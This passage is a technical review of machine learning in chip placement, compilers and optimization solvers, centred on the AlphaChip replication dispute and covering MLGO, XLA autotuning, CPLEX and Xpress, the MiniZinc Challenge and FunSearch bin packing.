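In June 2021, researchers at Google published a paper in *Nature* on a reinforcement-learning method for laying out chips. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, for several generations of its AI chips. But a second group at Google and researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods did better with less computation. The two sides disagree about baselines, hardware, training, and test circuits. Similar disagreements arose in the re-evaluations of graph and routing solvers.

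### What a good placement is

A chip block contains standard cells, which are small gates, and macros, which are much larger parts such as memory arrays. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that they don't overlap and the cells and wires fit well around them. Ariane, an open-source processor core that both sides use as a test case, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells.

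Engineers can reliably judge the quality of a placement only after commercial software has placed the cells and routed the wires. They then look at power, area, wire length and timing. If three signals arrive 50, 30 and 20 picoseconds late, the worst negative slack is the largest delay, 50 picoseconds, and the total negative slack is the sum, 100 picoseconds.

Routing takes too long to repeat for thousands of trial layouts, so Google's method optimizes a quick estimate, the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula:

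proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

- Wirelength: for each net (a group of pins that a wire must connect), the program takes the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the pins. Pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5) give 3 + 4 = 7. It averages these over all nets and divides by the width plus the height of the chip.
- Density: how full the fullest 10 percent of the grid cells are.
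- Congestion: how much of the space for wires is in use, averaged over the worst 5 percent of values.

One AlphaChip placement of Ariane scores 0.092 for wirelength, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion, for a proxy cost of 0.761 (lower is better). The formula doesn't include timing, and its weights are uncertain. The *Nature* article gives 0.01 for density and congestion, while Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both.

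### Google's method and its rivals

Google's method builds a layout like this:

1. The program divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters.
2. A graph neural network turns the netlist, the list of all connections, into numbers that describe each macro and its surroundings.
3. A second network gives each available grid cell a probability, and the program places the next macro accordingly. It repeats this until all macros have a place.
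4. A force-directed method, which treats connections as springs, positions the clusters.
5. The program computes the proxy cost. The reward is the negative of this cost.

On Ariane, the networks therefore make 133 choices before they receive any feedback, and that feedback is a single number. Finding out which choices helped takes a very large number of trial layouts. Programs called experience collectors generate these layouts in parallel.

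Pre-training is supposed to reduce this effort. Google trained the networks on 20 other blocks for 48 hours before adapting them to each new one. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could produce in six. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led the work, and Jeff Dean is its most senior author.

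Simulated annealing, an engineered method from the 1980s, starts with a complete layout and tries random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the layout's score by *d* with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the temperature *T* falls during the run. When *T* is 0.005, a change that worsens the score by 0.005 has a 37 percent chance of being accepted. When *T* has fallen to 0.001, the chance is 0.7 percent. Accepting some bad changes early helps the program avoid getting stuck on mediocre layouts.

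Analytical placement is much faster because it approximates the wirelength with a smooth formula and moves all components at once to reduce that estimate. RePlAce, a program from San Diego, also treats the components as electric charges that repel each other, which prevents crowding.

### The *Nature* results and the internal comparison

The *Nature* article reported final measures for five blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its AI chip, and claimed better results than human designers, RePlAce and simulated annealing. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, objects that the comparison with annealing left out the final measures, that the article's six-hour figure excluded pre-training, and that the article did not give the number or sizes of the macros in the blocks. He also argues that Google misused RePlAce by giving it clustered cells, although it is designed to place cells individually.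 Goldie and her co-authors say they consulted Andrew Kahng, a developer of RePlAce, about its settings before publication.

*Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, a critical comparison by the second group at Google and some outside co-authors, gave annealing two more kinds of moves and a better starting layout. According to Markov, a co-author, annealing then typically reached a lower proxy cost than reinforcement learning in less time. The group used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. On one crowded IBM circuit, Google's method produced wires 60 percent longer than RePlAce's.

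Google did not allow the internal critics to publish their work. Goldie and colleagues report that an independent committee within the company found the critics' conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say they gave the committee simple scripts with which reinforcement learning beat the improved annealing. Outsiders can't check either side's account on the TPU blocks, which are secret. On the public IBM circuits, the San Diego group later reached the same conclusion as the internal critics, using its own version of annealing.

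### The San Diego tests of 2023

Google released its code, under the name Circuit Training, in January 2022. It provided two components only as finished programs without source code, so Cheng and colleagues worked out how they function and rewrote them. They tested three open-source designs in 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre technology. Markov summarizes the results as a clear ranking in quality, with a commercial tool from Cadence first, annealing second and Google's method third. He cites these running times in hours for the 45-nanometre versions:

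| Design | Google's code | Simulated annealing | Cadence tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 32.31 | 12.50 | 0.05 |
| BlackParrot | 50.51 | 12.50 | 0.33 |
| MemPool Group | 81.23 | 12.50 | 1.97 |

The Cadence tool took three minutes for Ariane, including the time to place the standard cells, which the other two methods leave to further software. Annealing had a fixed budget of 12.5 hours, which is not the time it needed. Google's code ran without pre-training, so its times don't show how fast the method is for a company that already has a trained model.

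Markov compared the San Diego results with the internal ones but ran no experiments of his own. He also pointed to a 2023 open contest in macro placement, which used 198 hidden designs. According to the participants' descriptions, the top six teams all used analytical methods without machine learning. Google did not take part, and the scoring penalized long running times, so the contest is only indirect evidence about AlphaChip.

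### Google's objections and the updated assessment

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run the method described in *Nature*. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) responded with new experiments in the latest version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. These are Google's main charges and the changes:

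| Charge | *Nature* | 2023 tests | Updated tests | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks | Yes |
| 20 times fewer experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 | Largely |
| Half the graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Training stopped before convergence | – | 200 rounds as the suggested length | 400 rounds, with repeats of failed runs | Largely |
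| Unrepresentative chips | TPU blocks below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm designs added | Partly |

Cheng and colleagues believe they have answered all the charges. They defend their use of eight graphics processors by citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends that number. They also used the same batch size (the amount of experience per training step) as the *Nature* work, so using eight processors should mainly make training slower. The charge about chips is harder to dismiss. One of the two new 7-nanometre technologies is an academic model of a manufacturing process, and the other tests use Google's public version of Ariane, which lacks the data needed to measure timing. None of the tests use TPU blocks.

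These are the results for MemPool Group, the largest open-source design, in the academic 7-nanometre technology. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.063 | 27.2 | 1,402 | 629 | 112.9 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 | 1,402 | 941 | 10.2 |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 | 1,387 | 820 | 0.6 |
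| Cadence tool | 1.541 | 23.3 | 1,343 | 225 | 1.1 |
| Human expert | 1.614 | 24.6 | 1,354 | 193 | under 12 |

AlphaChip did best on the proxy cost, which it optimizes, but it produced the longest wires. Its signals were also about three times as late in total as those of the Cadence tool or the human expert. The human expert had the worst proxy cost and the best timing.

Annealing beat pre-trained AlphaChip on wirelength in seven of the nine combinations of design and technology and on proxy cost in six, while AlphaChip had better timing in more than half. The two methods therefore performed more similarly than Markov's summary suggests. AlphaChip also beat annealing on proxy cost for MemPool Group in all three technologies, possibly because annealing had time for fewer rounds of changes on such a large design. The Cadence tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases, and human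 experts generally beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs.

The test procedure may favour the Cadence tool somewhat. Before the comparison, Cadence software adapted each netlist to a macro placement that the same tool had produced, and every method then started from the adapted netlist. This bias could not explain why the human experts also did better than AlphaChip.

Google was right that pre-training matters, but its benefit was inconsistent. On the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, the pre-trained model produced wires 31 percent shorter than a model trained from scratch did, but 15 percent longer than annealing did. On an enlarged version of Google's Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed and the pre-trained model succeeded, but annealing produced shorter wires and a slightly lower proxy cost in 10 hours instead of 189. On the ordinary Ariane designs, however, pre-trained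 models took about as long as untrained ones to reach a good solution, which contradicts the large reduction in time that Google reported.

Cheng and colleagues also got a better proxy cost on Google's public Ariane design (0.761) than the reference result in Google's repository (0.787). This is good evidence that they ran the software properly, at least on Ariane.

The running times were slow partly because training ran about 2.6 times more slowly on their hardware than on Google's. AlphaChip took 36 hours on the 45-nanometre Ariane with twice the suggested number of rounds, so the suggested number would take roughly seven hours on Google's machines. That is close to the time claimed in *Nature*, but still far longer than three minutes.

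The cost of computation may not matter much for chip placement. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues cite, the AlphaChip run on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. For a mass-produced chip, $2,100 is a small price for even slightly lower power consumption. Whether AlphaChip's layouts are better matters more.

### When a better proxy isn't a better chip

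Cheng and colleagues measured how well the proxy cost predicts the final results, using 30 placements of Ariane with low proxy costs. In a random pair of these placements, the one with the lower proxy cost has shorter final wires about 70 percent of the time and lower power about 66 percent of the time. It has better total negative slack only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in the 2023 study because it left out placements with high proxy costs. Including them would probably raise the correlation, since a terrible placement tends to be bad by every measure. But an optimizer has to choose among good placements, for which the proxy gives little information about timing. Goldie and colleagues answer that weak proxies can still work, since language models also train on a noisy signal, the next word. They add that the proxy's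 weights may need adjusting for older technologies. The updated test used a 7-nanometre design and still found almost no relationship between the proxy and timing, although an academic model of a 7-nanometre process may not behave like Google's process.

Other AI-based placers share AlphaChip's problem. ChiPBench, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested six of them on 20 circuits and followed each layout through to the final measures. Methods that did well on intermediate measures still gave unsatisfactory final results. Annealing has the same weakness when it optimizes the same proxy, so better search alone won't solve the problem.

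One of the criticisms of Google is now much weaker. The 2023 study found that AlphaChip benefited from cell positions that commercial software had computed beforehand. The *Nature* article did not mention these positions, which helped to form the clusters, and wirelength was up to 10 percent better with them. In the updated tests, on a different version of Ariane, leaving them out did no harm. Goldie and colleagues found the same on a TPU block. It is still fair to criticize the article for not mentioning the positions, but they probably don't explain Google's results.

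### What Google has deployed

Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in its successor Trillium, and seven in Google's Axion processor. They say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, and that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* also mentions three TPU generations, while SVDaily's *Ricursive Intelligence Scores $400 Million Series A* (2026) gives four.

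Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive in late 2025 to design chips with AI. The company raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. In October, Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reported their claim that AlphaChip once arranged components in a doughnut shape that surprised engineers but worked better.

These deployments show that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse on the same blocks. Google has not published the blocks or the competing layouts. Outsiders can't check how many attempts each layout took or how much engineers changed it afterwards.

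Markov speculates that Google might use the method on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, to try out its own product. He also suggests it might be useful for successive revisions of the same block, where pre-training should help most. Goldie and colleagues call the idea that Google would accept inferior layouts absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project. They add that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip scored better on the metrics. Google's incentives make it unlikely that the layouts are bad. But Google could reasonably use a method that is only as good as the alternatives if it fits its workflow, so its choice is weak evidence that AlphaChip is better.

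The best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind study from May 2020, described by Goldie and colleagues. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by final measures, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This is a better test than a comparison of proxy costs, but the data are not public, and Goldie and colleagues say software licences forbid naming the commercial tools in such a comparison. It is also unclear how well those tools were configured for the TPU blocks.

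### The editorial and legal disputes

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the article saying that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum without retracting the article. Goldie and colleagues regard this as full vindication and quote an editor's message that there was "little that actually needs correcting". After the replication attempt, Kahng retracted the commentary he had written to introduce the article in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody outside the original team had published a successful reproduction by November 2025. Goldie and colleagues say that a separate team at Google replicated the results before releasing the code.

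Almost everyone involved has a stake in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini's company builds on AlphaChip's reputation. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, reviewed the *Nature* article and supervised Markov's doctorate. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Goldie and colleagues accuse him of hiding this job and his part in the internal comparison when he published his analysis in a journal in November 2024. He had disclosed both in the April 2024 version.

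Satrajit Chatterjee, whose team at Google wrote the internal comparison, brought the lawsuit after Google dismissed him in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination and under a Californian law that protects whistleblowers. In *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he says that Google punished him for reporting suspected fraud in the research. Google had earlier given him a written warning for an unprofessional tone and for fraud claims it considered not credible. In a sworn statement that Goldie and colleagues quote, a Google investigator says Chatterjee told her that he suspected fraud but had no evidence.

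The judge dismissed some of Chatterjee's other claims but tentatively allowed his whistleblower claim to proceed in July 2023 (Bloomberg, 2023). A ruling in August confirmed that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, without deciding whether they were true. No later decision in the case appears to be public. Even a final judgment might not settle the technical question, since a court could decide whether Google retaliated against Chatterjee without deciding which placer is better.

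### An experiment that could settle it

The 2020 blind study was mostly well designed, and an independent laboratory could repeat it with current methods. The laboratory would choose about 20 recent TPU blocks that were not used in AlphaChip's training, and Google would supply them under a confidentiality agreement. Google's engineers would run AlphaChip with full pre-training and as many processors as they wanted, which would remove objections about its setup. The San Diego group would run annealing, the vendors would configure their commercial tools, and human experts would also place each block.

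The laboratory would route every layout with the same software and publish timing, power and wirelength only as percentages of the human result, to limit what it discloses about the chips. It would run each automatic method several times per block, because AlphaChip can succeed in one run and fail in the next with identical settings. It would also repeat the comparison with equal computing budgets to find out whether any advantage comes from the method or the hardware. Google and the software vendors would have to agree to this, and the vendors would have to waive the licence terms that prevent such comparisons.

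## Deployment records: compilers and commercial solvers

AlphaChip is one of several learned methods that companies use in production. A company that keeps such a method for years has presumably found that the gain persists as the surrounding software changes, that failures are rare or harmless, and that the benefit justifies the upkeep. Benchmarks rarely test any of this. But deployment records leave out the trials that failed, and the company usually chooses the baseline and measures the gain on private data. For compilers and commercial solvers, the developers have at least published how the learned parts work and roughly how much they improve performance.

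### Three decisions inside a compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine code and improves it along the way in steps called passes. LLVM, an open-source compiler framework, is the basis of Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++. Engineers have tuned the rules in LLVM's passes for years. Researchers have tried to replace at least three kinds of these rules with learned ones.

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Suppose a function takes 60 bytes and each call to it takes 10. Inlining one call adds 50 bytes, but the compiler can sometimes use that call's arguments to simplify the copy. If this saves 20 bytes, the program grows by 30. If there are no other calls, the compiler can also delete the original function, and the program shrinks by 30 instead. With two calls, inlining both leaves the size unchanged, while inlining only one adds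 30 bytes. The right decision for one call therefore depends on the decisions for the others.

Register allocation decides which of a program's values to keep in the processor's registers, its fastest and scarcest storage. When a program needs more values at once than there are registers, some have to be kept in memory. Suppose there are three values and two registers, and the program uses two of the values in a loop that runs a million times and the third only once afterwards. The allocator should keep the third in memory. In real programs, it has to estimate how often each piece of code will run.

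The order of the passes matters too. If a function receives the number 3 as its argument, inlining lets a later pass calculate with that 3 at compile time, but the compiler misses this optimization if the two passes run in the reverse order. Ten passes can run in 3.6 million orders even if each runs only once.

Learned pass ordering has mostly remained in research. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) connected learned pass ordering and three other learned decisions to LLVM. But LLVM's documentation page *Machine Learning* lists learned versions of only two decisions, inlining for size and evicting values from registers. In 2024 Meta released LLM Compiler, a family of language models trained on compiler code, which could propose a list of passes for a given program. Meta reported that it achieved 77 percent of the improvement found by an automatic search. More recent work,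 such as *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to write the compiler's decision rules rather than to make the decisions.

### How MLGO trains a network to inline

MLGO is Google's framework for using learned models to make decisions in LLVM. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) first used it to replace the hand-written inlining rule for programs that have to be small. They started with size because it is easy to measure exactly, whereas speed measurements are noisy.

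They treat inlining as a sequence of decisions:

- State: 11 numbers describe the current call and its surroundings, such as the number of code blocks in both functions, how many places use the called function, and how many of its arguments are constants.
- Action: inline the call or leave it.
- Reward: the number of bytes saved.

The reward for a single decision is hard to measure because the inliner works on intermediate code, before the compiler produces machine code. Trofin and colleagues compile the whole file and use the total saving as the reward for every decision in it. A similar problem arises in AlphaChip, whose networks receive a single number after placing all the macros.

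Training starts from a network that imitates LLVM's manual rule. Trofin and colleagues then tried two ways of improving it. In the first, policy gradient, the network gives a probability of inlining each call, and the compiler chooses at random according to these probabilities. The trainer changes the network's weights *θ* in the direction

(*R* − *B*) × ∇ log *π*(decisions)

where *R* is the total saving, *B* is the saving with the manual rule, and *π* is the probability that the network gave to the decisions the compiler took. If the manual rule saves 5,000 bytes in a file and the network saves 5,300, all the network's decisions in that file become slightly more probable. That includes the bad ones, but over thousands of files bad decisions coincide with poor results more often and become less probable.

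The second method, evolution strategies, makes small random changes to the network's weights, compiles files with each changed version, and moves the weights towards the versions that saved most. It needs only the final sizes and no record of individual decisions, which makes it simpler to set up. It also needs far more compiling:

| | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, deeper network |
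|---|---|---|---|
| Size reduction | 4.95% | 3.74% | 5.94% |
| Parallel data collection | 100 | 488 | 488 |
| Training time | 12 hours | 60 hours | 150 hours |
| Total machine effort (product of the two) | 1,200 | 29,280 | 73,200 |

The baseline is LLVM's own setting for minimizing program size. The training code came from the same Google search application used as the test program. The networks also reduced the size of other programs, including Clang.

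The engineers build the trained network into the compiler as ordinary machine code and don't change it while the compiler is in use. The same source code therefore always produces the same program, which many build systems depend on. The network cannot make the program incorrect, because the compiler checks separately whether it may inline a call. A bad network could still make the code grow so much that later passes become slow, so Trofin and colleagues set a hard limit on growth.

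The network adds little to compile time. On one large file, inlining took 10 percent longer, but inlining is only 10 to 15 percent of compile time, so the whole compilation took about 1 percent longer. The network runs only during compilation, while users benefit every time they download or run the program. A branching network in a MIP solver, however, has to save at least as much time as it uses within the same run.

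### What MLGO saves and where it runs

Google's *MLGO* (2022) reports that learned inlining made programs 3 to 7 percent smaller, and that the gain was slightly lower three months after training. The C++ code of Fuchsia, an operating system for Google's smart-home devices, shrank by 6.3 percent. Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, report savings of up to 20 percent, but little can be inferred about typical programs from this best case.

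The gains in speed are smaller. In *MLGO Regalloc*, Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a network to decide which values to evict from registers. It let selected Google applications handle 0.3 to 1.5 percent more queries per second. Even 1.5 percent is worth having, because a service that needs 10,000 machines could manage with about 150 fewer. However, the range covers only the selected applications, and Brevdo and colleagues don't report results for the ones they left out.

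According to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*, Google has used the inlining network in Fuchsia since about 2020 and in Chrome on Android since mid-2022. It also uses the network for cloud software that must fit on a fixed-size disk partition. It has used the register network for applications such as Search and the database Bigtable since 2022. In an October 2025 talk, Chen and colleagues listed mobile Chrome, Fuchsia and the Android Search app as current users of learned inlining.

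*Magellan* provides the best evidence that the gain lasts. The inlining network was then about two years old and had not been retrained, but it still reduced the size of more than ten production programs by an average of 8.52 percent. This test covers a much longer period than most experiments with learned solvers, although Google ran it on its own software. C++ rules written by a language model did about as well on the same programs, with an average reduction of 8.79 percent. LLVM's manual rule evidently left a lot of room for improvement, which either a neural network or new C++ rules could provide.

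Adoption outside Google's products is harder to judge. Both networks are optional in LLVM, and the manual rules remain the default. Building the compiler with Trofin and colleagues' version also requires extra software. Learned inlining has also been hard to extend from reducing code size to improving speed. Chen and colleagues explain that the reward is difficult to model for data-centre software because this means running large programs and measuring small differences in noisy results.

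A network also changes how engineers fix mistakes. If a manual rule makes a bad decision, an engineer can read the rule and change a line. With MLGO, Trofin and colleagues suggest first adding the bad case to the training files and retraining. If that fails, they suggest looking for missing inputs, and finally asking a machine-learning expert. If a release can't wait, the engineer can switch back to the manual rule for the affected file.

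### Tensor compilers and long searches

Compilers for neural networks can use much more computation per decision. The programs they compile consist mainly of a few operations on large arrays of numbers, called tensors. The code for one such operation, such as matrix multiplication, is called a kernel and may run billions of times.

To multiply two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, the program divides each one into tiles that fit into the chip's small, fast memory. It could use 256 tiles of 64 by 64 or 64 tiles of 128 by 128. Larger tiles require less copying from slow memory, but tiles that are too large don't fit. The best size depends on the chip and on other choices, such as the order of the loops and which operations the compiler merges.

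The open-source compiler TVM and its later search system Ansor use a learned cost model to find good combinations:

1. The program generates many versions of a kernel.
2. The model predicts how fast each version will run.
3. The program runs the most promising versions on the chip and measures their times.
4. It retrains the model on these times and repeats the process.

If each measurement takes a second, testing 10,000 versions of a kernel takes 2.8 hours. If the model ranks them in ten seconds and the program measures only the 200 ranked highest, the search takes three and a half minutes. The program makes its final choice from measured times, so a poor prediction can make it miss a fast kernel but not mistake a slow one for a fast one. SMAC uses the same principle to tune solvers. TVM originally needed experts to write a template of possible choices for each type of kernel, while Ansor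 generates the choices from more general rules.

XLA is Google's compiler for neural networks. *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers* tuned it for 150 models on Google's TPUs. The models ran an average of 5 percent faster than with XLA's heavily optimized defaults, and up to 2.4 times faster. According to an invited NeurIPS talk on the same work, the learned cost model outperformed a carefully engineered formula for predicting running times.

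*CATWILD* (Cano, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Google turned this tuner into a permanent service. Every day it finds the computations that use the most TPU time, spends 12 hours looking for better compiler settings, and stores the best ones for the next time someone compiles the same computation. The compiler's options can be combined in about 137 billion ways. In three experiments, the first hour of searching produced 65 to 85 percent of the maximum speedup, and the rest came over roughly the next three hours.

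Such a search would be far too slow during normal compiling, since 60 percent of compilations finish within ten seconds, but it takes little compute compared with training a large model. A training run on 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, and a 5 percent speedup saves about 34,000 of them. Cano and colleagues estimate that tuning saves 8 to 30 times what it costs, though they add that it may not be worthwhile for small organizations.

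CATWILD tunes workloads that account for about 70 percent of Google's TPU training time, though not all of them use the tuned settings. Average speedups are 5 to 15 percent for whole computations and 10 to 25 percent for single operations. The figures for whole computations are predictions, because testing on thousands of chips would be too expensive. The tuner instead runs the program on one chip and uses learned models to estimate how long communication between chips would take. The average error on four types of chip was between 2 and 4.8 percent, and the top of that range is close to the smallest predicted speedup.

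Learning has a limited role here. A learned model predicts communication times, but in the three search experiments a genetic-style algorithm searched for settings by varying and recombining good ones. XLA is still the compiler that applies the chosen settings. Cano and colleagues also found that tuning a few broad options worked better than making a separate decision for every operation.

Tuned settings can reduce a model's accuracy, a risk that learned inlining avoids. A different tile size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. In one case a single change reduced a model's accuracy by 2 percent, and four such changes together reduced it by 20 percent. CATWILD compares the tuned output with the default output, but this doesn't catch every error. Mainly because of this risk, teams have withdrawn workloads that make up about 20 percent of training time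 from tuning.

The gains also shrink as the compiler improves. Google's engineers study the best settings and build some of them into XLA's defaults, which helps users who never tune anything. On two of the four chip types in the evaluation, whole-computation tuning gained less because XLA's engineered cost models already suited those chips better. Language models may find further gains by writing kernels, and *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues) provides 50 TPU workloads for testing this.

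### Learned choices in CPLEX and Xpress

Commercial MIP solvers have adopted less machine learning than the amount of research might suggest. In *Machine Learning in MIP Solvers*, Berthold (2024) lists about 50 publications on machine learning for optimization and says that general-purpose solvers use only a few of the methods by default. Berthold works for FICO, which makes the solver Xpress, so he has no obvious reason to understate its use of learning.

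His explanation is that branching, which has attracted the most research, is a poor place to start. Solvers already have sophisticated branching rules, problems vary enormously, and nobody is sure which features a model should use. Learning is more promising for choosing between two options when developers know which features matter but have no good rule for the choice.

The first learned decision in a commercial MIP solver was whether to linearize an objective that contains products of variables, such as *xy*. If *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, the solver can replace the product with a new variable *z* and three linear constraints: *z* ≤ *x*, *z* ≤ *y* and *z* ≥ *x* + *y* − 1. This makes the problem larger and can make it much faster or much slower to solve. Lodi explains in the Mathematical Optimization Society's *Optima 107* (2025) that Bonami and colleagues solved many problems both ways and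 trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to predict which way was better. CPLEX has used their method by default since version 12.10. Lodi considers such configuration decisions the area where learning has most influenced solvers, but doesn't give the size of the gain.

Xpress uses learning to choose how to scale a problem. Suppose a workshop can make up to 100 boxes, but only if it buys a tool. The constraint is *x* ≤ 100*b*, where *x* is the number of boxes and *b* is 1 if the workshop buys the tool. Counting boxes in hundreds turns this into *x* ≤ *b*, which removes the large coefficient. In Berthold's version of this example, good scaling lowers the condition number from about 245 to 25. This number is an upper limit on how much a small change in the input, such as a rounding error, can alter the result.

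FICO's Xpress solver can scale a problem's coefficients by two standard methods, neither of which is always better. It tries both, compares how widely the coefficients are spread afterwards, and uses a linear regression to predict which method will give the more stable solve. On numerically difficult problems, this reduced violated solutions by 12 percent and failures of the dual simplex method, which solves the relaxed problems, by 64 percent. It also made the simplex method about 10 percent faster on FICO's tests, but most of the benefit was in reliability, which solving times alone don't show.

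A second model in Xpress warns users that rounding errors may affect their results, but does not change the search. Without the model, the solver could detect this risk only through a slow calculation that is off by default. In a test on 1,558 problems, the model missed two of the 130 risky ones and gave 35 unnecessary warnings.

The third model decides whether to keep adding cuts after the first node. Berthold reports that these local cuts help significantly on 45 percent of problems and hurt on 23 percent. *Machine Learning for Cutting Planes in Integer Programming* (2023) reports that always choosing correctly would make Xpress 11.36 percent faster on a large part of MIPLIB 2017. A random forest made it 8.5 percent faster on the training problems and 3.3 percent faster on new ones.

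FICO then trained a forest on more than 3,000 customer problems and tested it more widely. As a precaution, Xpress switches local cuts off only if more than 70 percent of the forest's trees predict that it should. *Learning to Use Local Cuts* (2022) reports an overall improvement of 1.44 percent on 5,530 problems, with nine more solved. The average is so small because the model changes the outcome for few problems. In a slightly different test by Berthold, it did so for only 480 of 5,331, and on those it reduced solving time by 15 percent.

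| Solver and decision | Learned model | Reported gain | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX: make the objective linear or not | Support vector machine | Not given by Lodi | On since version 12.10 |
| Xpress: scaling method | Linear regression | 64% fewer dual simplex failures on difficult problems | Not given by Berthold |
| Xpress: warning about rounding errors | Random forest | 98% correct | Warning appears in the solver's log |
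| Xpress: local cuts | Random forest | 1.44% overall | On |

Berthold calls single-digit improvements on such varied test sets "a celebrated success", and most engineered changes to a mature solver probably gain no more. But Koch and colleagues found that MIP solvers improved by 22 percent a year between 2001 and 2020, and at that rate a 1.44 percent gain takes less than a month. Berthold also tested a learned method for selecting cuts in SCIP. It reduced the average number of nodes but increased the average solving time. Deployment records seldom include failed or mixed trials like this one.

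Huawei has taken learning further in its OptVerse solver. Its researchers describe using graph networks to choose a starting point for the simplex method, and reinforcement learning to simplify problems and select cuts. They compare the whole solver with CPLEX and SCIP, so the comparison doesn't show how much learning contributes.

### The MiniZinc Challenge 2026

Contests give a more open comparison than vendors' own tests. MiniZinc is a language for describing scheduling, routing and other constraint problems, and its annual challenge runs many solvers on the same models. The 2026 edition used 20 kinds of problem, including warehouse planning, vehicle routing and puzzles. Solvers score points in pairwise comparisons, first on the quality of their answers and then on time. In the fixed category the model gives the search order, and in the free category each solver chooses its own. These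 are the medals each solver won, according to MiniZinc (2026):

| Solver | Fixed | Free | Parallel | Open | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools CP-SAT | Gold | Gold | Gold | Gold | – |
| OR-Tools CP-SAT, local-search version | – | – | – | – | Silver |
| PicatSAT | – | Silver | Silver | – | – |
| Pumpkin | Silver | Bronze | – | – | – |
| Choco-solver (two versions) | Bronze | – | Bronze | – | – |
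| Parasol | – | – | – | Silver | – |
| CUFE | – | – | – | Bronze | – |
| QiuQi-MIXSolver | – | – | – | – | Gold |
| Yuck | – | – | – | – | Bronze |

CP-SAT is an engineered solver from Google, which also developed MLGO and CATWILD. It combines clause learning, as in SAT solvers, with linear relaxations and many specialized search methods. PicatSAT translates problems into SAT, and Pumpkin also learns clauses, so clause learning was far more prominent among the medal winners than machine learning.

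The medals don't show whether CP-SAT is better than the leading commercial solvers. The organisers entered Gurobi 12 and CPLEX themselves, which made both ineligible for prizes, and both had to work with automatic translations of the models into mixed-integer programs. The mix of problems also favours general-purpose solvers over a machine-learning model trained on one family of problems. Still, the results favour an engineered solver in 2026 for a user who needs to solve many kinds of constraint problem.

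## Language models that write code for existing algorithms

Code search avoids the run-time overhead of a learned component because the finished rule runs as ordinary code, without the language model. The extra time *c* per decision in the break-even formula is therefore no larger than for a rule of similar complexity written by an expert. Developers spend computing time on the search once, as they do on training a network.

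### A bin-packing rule, step by step

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a code-search system from Google DeepMind. One of its test problems was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program has to put each one in a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

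The search works like this:

1. Seed: a programmer writes a program with a fixed part and one function that may change. Here the fixed part scores every open bin with room for the item and uses the one with the highest score. If no bin has room, it opens a new one.
2. Proposal: the search picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring good ones, and puts them in a prompt in order of quality. The language model writes the next version.
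3. Evaluation: another program runs the new version on a set of test problems. It discards versions that crash, take too long or return invalid answers, and scores the rest.
4. Selection: the new version goes into a database with its score, and the search returns to step 2.

Best fit is a natural seed. Its score is the space left in the bin after adding the item, with a minus sign. Suppose the language model proposes an extra penalty for leaving a gap of 1, which few items can fill:

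```
def score(item, room):
    left = room - item
    penalty = 10 if left == 1 else 0   # the proposed change
    return -left - penalty
```

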